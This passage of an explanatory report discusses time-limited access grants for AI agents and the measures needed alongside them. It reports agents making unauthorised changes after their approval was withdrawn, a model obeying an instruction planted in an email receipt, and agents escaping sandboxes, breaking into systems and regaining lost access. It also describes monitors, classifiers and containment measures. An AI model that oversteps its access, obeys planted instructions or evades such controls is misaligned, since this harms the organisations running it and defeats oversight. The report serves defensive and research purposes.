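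A new rule revoking access takes time to spread because AWS runs its access-management service from data centres around the world. At AWS, as at Google Cloud, a policy change may need a few minutes to take effect. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a cut-off that blocks everyone who took on the role before the administrator acted or within about 30 seconds afterwards. The extra 30 seconds are meant to catch sessions that began while the rule was spreading. All users of the role are cut off and may lose unsaved work, so staff might hesitate to do this on suspicion alone. Giving each agent its own role would make the decision easier. AWS's *Revoke user access* also recommends automating the steps in advance.

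A credential with a built-in expiry time avoids most of this delay because no new rule has to reach every data centre. This is a good reason to prefer planned expiry to revocation, even when an administrator is available to revoke access.

A program can also keep using an old permission. The joint guidance warns that if a system checks permissions only when it starts, an intruder can exploit an outdated approval. In its example, a customer support agent keeps relying on stored decisions after someone compromises one of its components, which opens up account functions that should need a new check each time. Open sessions can have a similar effect. Microsoft notes that people editing a document together may keep their access until they close it.

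Automatic renewal can turn short grants into standing access. When a token expires, the program that holds it normally requests another, and the issuer can apply its rules again. If the rules haven't changed, the agent gets the new token, so a series of one-hour tokens can last all year. On AWS, revoking a role's current sessions does not block anyone who takes on the role again more than about 30 seconds later. The operator must therefore withdraw the agent's right to request the role as well as end its current session.

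### Jobs that continue after approval ends

An agent may read an approval, spend several minutes preparing a change, and make the change after somebody has withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models in this situation. The models' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on.

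Each model had 36 runs in which it received no notice of the change and 36 in which it did. These are the numbers of runs in which three of the models completed the task with an unauthorised change:

| Model | No notice | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |

In many runs the agent had no way to find out that its approval had ended, so the high numbers in the first column are not evidence of deliberate disobedience. Telling the agent made a large difference. Giving it a tool to check was less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol used the tool after its approval ended in 34 of 36 runs and made only two unauthorised changes, whereas Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes.

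In another test, agents fixed software bugs and published the results. When the publishing service didn't recheck the owner's approval, the three strongest models published to the live system in all 12 runs in which the owner had withdrawn it. When the service checked at the moment of publication, it blocked every such attempt. In 11 of 12 runs, the agents then published to a test system, which their instructions allowed, so the check didn't stop all useful work.

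This kind of check can be fast. Santos-Grueiro's version added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds. It is harder if one service holds the approval and another holds the data, since the approval could change while a message travels between them. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use permission for one exact change, with a short lifetime. The permission can survive revocation, but only for a limited time:

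latest possible use = lifetime of the permission + 2 × largest clock error

If the permission lasts ten seconds and the clocks are accurate to within one second, nobody can use it more than 12 seconds after it is issued. This holds only if every change goes through the check. The limit doesn't help if the shop's agent can start a deletion by another route, or if the database checks the approval once and then deletes records for an hour.

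### Evidence on whether time limits reduce harm

There is little evidence that just-in-time access leads to fewer or smaller incidents. Badman and Kosinski, Microsoft and the joint guidance all recommend it, but none of them compares incidents at organisations with and without it. The comparison would be difficult, because an organisation that adopts just-in-time access may well improve its monitoring and backups at the same time.

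The existing experiments test whether the mechanism works. In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026), agents' website sessions ended correctly at expiry in all five trials of each condition. This is reassuring about that system's timer, but the experiment didn't measure what an agent might have done before the timer ran out.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, come closer to testing harm. They had a small model, Qwen2 7B, read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original in a simulated email system. In 12 of the 24 runs, they planted an instruction in the delivery receipt to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to obey every time. The second message went out in the nine runs where the model still had permission to send, but not in the three where each permission expired after the step that needed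 it. The model completed its assigned task in all 24 runs.

The permissions that stopped the second message expired at the end of a step rather than after a set number of minutes. The 12 runs with the planted instruction averaged about 30 to 40 seconds, so a half-hour limit on the whole task would not have stopped the message. This supports the six agencies' advice to drop elevated rights as soon as the task is done.

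Yu and colleagues also illustrate why granting permissions only on demand isn't enough. Suppose a job has three steps, each of which needs a different permission. If the system grants all three at the start and leaves them in place, the agent has two unnecessary permissions at each step, for a total of six. If the system grants each permission when the agent first needs it but never withdraws any, the agent has zero, then one, then two unnecessary permissions, for a total of three. Also withdrawing each permission after its step reduces the total to zero.

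This was a very small test, with one model, one email task and one planted instruction. The three runs with expiring permissions followed the same course, so they provide little more evidence than a single run. The researchers also told the system exactly which permission each step required, which a real organisation would have to work out for itself. Yu and colleagues present the result as showing that the method can work, and don't claim that it would work as well elsewhere.

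### Theft, error and deliberate overreach

A time limit protects best against theft when the thief has an old copy of a credential, can't request a new one, and doesn't know when the next grant will begin. The credential also has to expire on time. A thief who copies it at a random point during a one-hour grant has 30 minutes left to use it on average, which is about the average breakout time. The limit bounds the harm only if the thief can't copy everything valuable or set up another way in before the credential expires.

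The credential an agent uses to request access may be more useful to an attacker than the temporary credential it receives. If the shop automatically approves every request from the agent, anyone who steals the first credential can get another hour of access whenever they want. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that the first credential only prove the agent's identity, with a separate check before the agent receives any power to act.

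An intruder already waiting inside the network needs to exploit only one grant. Mandiant found that intruders go undetected for a median of 14 days, which would include about ten grants.

Besides preventing accidents outside the elevated task, a time limit can limit the harm from a mistake that does damage gradually, provided that the agent's work actually stops at expiry and the damage doesn't keep growing afterwards. It would help if the agent were mistakenly changing 1,000 prices an hour, but not if it had deleted the whole price list in the first minute. Santos-Grueiro's results suggest that a notice that access has ended should also help an honest agent.

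An agent that deliberately oversteps may ignore the notice, so the service itself has to refuse its requests. The limit then bounds the harm only if the agent:

- needs longer to do serious damage than all the access it can get, including repeated grants and help from other agents
- cannot save its progress and continue in a later grant
- cannot create or find another way in, as OpenAI's agents did within three days of losing their access
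- cannot leave a job running that continues the damage.

These conditions are hard to meet, but an organisation has many chances to notice misuse by an agent that needs many grants. If an agent could save its progress, a task as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on the Zero Energy network would take 16 one-hour grants, or more than three weeks at one grant each working day. Suppose the organisation reviews the records after every grant and has an independent 10% chance of spotting the misuse each time. It would have an 81% chance of noticing over the 16 reviews. If the agent could do the damage in a single grant, the chance would be 10%, and the review would come after the damage.

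## What has to accompany a time limit for it to work?

A 30-minute limit does little to prevent harm that takes less than 30 minutes. Other measures can reduce what the agent can access, slow it down, make its actions reversible or remove what it leaves behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI adopted several of these measures after the incidents of July 2026, and national security agencies recommend most of them to any organisation that uses agents.

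### Narrow scope

An administrator role lets the shop's agent change anything in the database. A narrower role might let it repair only the orders table, keeping the other tables, the user accounts and the backups out of its reach for the whole window. Microsoft recommends limiting roles by system, type of data and operation, and separating read and write permissions. The agent could then diagnose the fault with read-only access and receive write access once it had identified what to change.

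The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. If it could write only to the folders that hold the software, it could still install the patch but not delete the logs.

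The main drawback of narrow roles is that somebody has to work out beforehand what a repair needs, and if the role is too narrow, the shop stays closed. Microsoft warns that the quickest way to create long-term risk is to grant a broad role to get a pilot moving and never narrow it. It also advises checking an agent's roles together, since several modest permissions can add up to a powerful one.

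There is some direct evidence that narrow scope works. In the email experiment by Yu and colleagues, the unwanted message went out only when the agent still had permission to send. PocketOS would have kept its database if the credential its agent found had only let it manage web addresses.

### Restricted network destinations

Nobody can undo a disclosure, so the organization running the agent has to prevent it. The usual method is to block all outgoing connections except those to a short list of addresses. Something outside the agent's machine has to enforce the list, or an agent that took control of the machine could change the list. OpenAI now uses network gateways and separate firewalls for this.

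An approved address can also become a way out, as OpenAI's internal service did in July. OpenAI has therefore extended its ban for high-risk work to indirect routes, and provides stored copies of web content for jobs that need it.

Blocking internet access would have prevented the break-ins by Anthropic's agents, but it also stops an agent from downloading tools or looking things up. If the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the agent still needs to reach them. Anthropic asks outside testers to allow only that connection by default, and to keep the key for it outside the agent's environment.

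### Caps on volume and rate

A cap makes the length of the window matter more:

maximum harm = cap per minute × minutes of access

If the shop caps the agent at 100 deleted rows a minute, the agent can delete at most 3,000 in half an hour, and cutting the window to 15 minutes halves that. At the same rate, deleting the 1.9 million rows in one of DataTalks.Club's tables would take more than 13 days. The cap has to count rows rather than commands, because a single command can delete a whole table. A cap on outgoing data works the same way and is most useful for protecting very large files.

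Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million cap might have stopped trading almost at once.

A cap slows down large legitimate changes unless someone raises it. It also does little about harm that takes only one small action, such as copying a password or sending a false tip to the police.

### Delays and protected backups

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, which gives the owner time to cancel. Such a delay protects the owner only if it covers every way of deleting the data and someone hears about the request in time.

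A delay can also defeat the purpose of a repair. If the shop's database stopped because its disk was full, a deletion that takes effect in two days won't reopen the shop tonight. In urgent cases, a person can approve the deletion immediately. The joint guidance recommends human approval before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

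Backups limit the harm from deletion and corruption if the agent's credentials can't change or delete them. Such backups saved PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. Separate copies cost money to store. Restoring them can also fail, so Microsoft recommends practising how to recover, disable the agent and replace its credentials before an emergency.

### Monitoring that can block as well as record

To limit the harm in a half-hour window, a monitor usually has to stop an action before it happens. The shop can learn what went wrong from a recording, but only afterward. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its internal cyber tests that sorts an agent's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. If an agent aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

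OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions. The reviewer can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on runs from the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI already knew these runs were harmful, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would interrupt an ordinary repair.

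Alerts to people are slower. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, but the two steps can still take an hour, which is twice the shop's access window.

Monitoring uses computing power, and false alarms stop legitimate work. No monitor will catch everything, so the other measures have to limit the damage from what it misses.

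### Rebuilding the environment after use

When the repair is over, the shop can delete the environment the agent ran in and create a new one from a trusted copy. This removes any notes, programs or credentials the agent left there, which limits the harm that continues after the window closes. The shop can't discard the database, so it has to compare the accounts and settings with a list it saved before the repair.

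As OpenAI found in July, rebuilding a system removes what an agent left on it but not the flaws in the software that the organisation reinstalls. It also can't remove anything the agent left elsewhere. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, to remove what its agents had posted there.

The shop would also lose useful notes, such as the cause of the last fault. It could keep a short report that a person has read and delete the rest.

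### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed

All three organisations announced reforms in August 2026, and Anthropic added another in October. Some of the measures were unfinished when announced.

| Organisation | In place when announced | In progress or promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; the 30-minute rule for severe alerts; technical blocks on internet access for high-risk work | Tighter network limits across all research computers; a tool to halt whole categories of tests at once; automatic shutdown if staff don't respond |
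| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks actions during internal cyber tests; stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests; rules for outside testers; no live internet access in internal evaluations (October) | Controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection; an updated classifier for some training that remained paused |
| AISI | A requirement to justify internet access for each test | Finer network controls in its simulated networks; monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test; extra checks that tasks are solvable |

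Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for outside testers add several more. Before a series of tests, the testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that each task is solvable, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which can turn out to be false.

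The October change followed the false police tip and similar cases. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Some of the unwanted actions happened during Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, so the suspension would not have prevented all of them.

OpenAI reports that these reforms caused significant costs and delays to its research, and Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic had already redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in April, but it concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. The announcements describe what each organisation did, but it is too early to tell how much safer the changes have made them.

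### What official guidance says about duration

The joint guidance, published in May 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes it needs. Under the guidance, access expires when the job ends, so a 30-minute limit would not count as safe in itself.

The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity and to prove it before every privileged action. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges. If it passes authority to another agent, the grant should have an expiry time and leave a record of who gave what to whom. Without an expiry time, an agent with 30 minutes of access could give another agent access that lasts all week.

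In the US, NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. It imposes no requirements. In a call for comments that closed on 2 April, NIST asked what new problems agents bring compared with other software, and which standards are already in use at organisations to manage their access.

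The agencies advise organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature. For the shop, this means accepting a slower repair if that makes mistakes easier to undo.

### The half-hour repair with these measures

In the worst plausible case under the original plan, the agent copies out the details of all 100,000 customers, deletes the database and the backups, and leaves behind a second administrator account.

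In the new plan, the agent first diagnoses the fault with read-only access to the error log and the database's settings. Meanwhile, the shop copies the database to storage that the agent can't reach. The 30 minutes begin only after a person approves the proposed repair.

The agent's temporary role lets it change the orders table, but not delete tables or create users. Its requests go through a gateway program that lets it read or change at most 1,000 rows and ends the session if it tries anything else. A firewall blocks every connection except those to the gateway and the model's provider. Once orders are working again, the shop cancels the role, checks the database's accounts and settings, and deletes the agent's environment.

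| Worst plausible loss | Time limit alone | With the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose details leak | 100,000 | None, or up to 1,000 if the firewall fails |
| Orders lost | All of them | Those from the last half-hour |
| Time offline | Days or longer | About two hours to restore the copy |
| Access left behind | An administrator account, until someone finds it | None |

A flaw in the database software could still give the agent administrator rights, which it might use to delete every table. But it would also have to defeat the firewall to take the customer list, and break into the separate storage to destroy the copy. This protection depends on the systems being separate. If one administrator password controlled all of them, an agent that got it could cause the original worst case.

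The new plan makes each repair slower because someone has to approve it. Suppose approval adds ten minutes and the shop takes $2,000 of orders an hour. With two repairs a month, the shop is closed for an extra four hours a year and misses $8,000 of orders. If the original worst case would cost $2 million, the plan is worth its cost as long as its measures prevent that case at least once every 250 years. At the illustrative rate of one misuse per 1,000 grants, the shop would have a misuse about every 42 years, though most would probably fall well short of the worst case.

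### Delay, approval fatigue and realistic testing

Approval at every step would make an agent nearly useless. At the pace of the busiest day at Hugging Face, an agent would take about 160 actions in half an hour, and someone who had to approve all of them would soon stop reading them. Anthropic found a similar problem when its automated system flagged flawed training environments. Human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

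The joint guidance therefore recommends classifying actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse. Approval from more than one agent can be enough for moderate-stakes actions, but high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. The organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the shop's case, one person approves one repair plan, and the gateway then enforces the limits.

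Restrictions can also make tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access and switched off developers' filters to learn what a capable attacker could do with a model. A model tested under tighter restrictions might look safer than it is. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when being evaluated, so a simulation that an agent recognises may reveal little about how it would treat a real website.

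But a closed test can still be demanding. AISI's Zero Energy tests showed a large jump in ability without an internet connection, though such a realistic network takes a long time to build. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work with outside testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its task.

### Security controls and better-behaved models

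Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motivations haven't changed, will try their hardest to find holes in the new defences. She wants common standards, enforced on every developer, so that models are no longer motivated to cheat.

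Anthropic partly agrees, noting that containment and monitoring can catch a dangerous action but don't address why the model took it. To study one possible cause, it trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. A developer can therefore make a model much more dangerous by rewarding the wrong behaviour in training, and can presumably make it safer by removing those rewards.

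But developers can't yet do this reliably. In April, Anthropic paused other changes to its training environments for about a month while it overhauled them, and flagged problems in more than 10%. Its agents still broke into real systems that spring and summer. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, but an organisation that grants access now has to use existing models. AISI argues that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its limits.

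The two approaches also reinforce each other:

expected loss = chance of misuse × average loss per misuse

Better-behaved models reduce the chance of misuse, while the measures in the shop's new plan mostly reduce the loss if misuse happens. If the chance and the loss each fall by 90%, the expected loss falls by 99%. Better behaviour also can't protect the shop from a thief who steals the agent's credential and uses it without the agent, but the narrow role, the row limit and the separate backup would still limit the damage.
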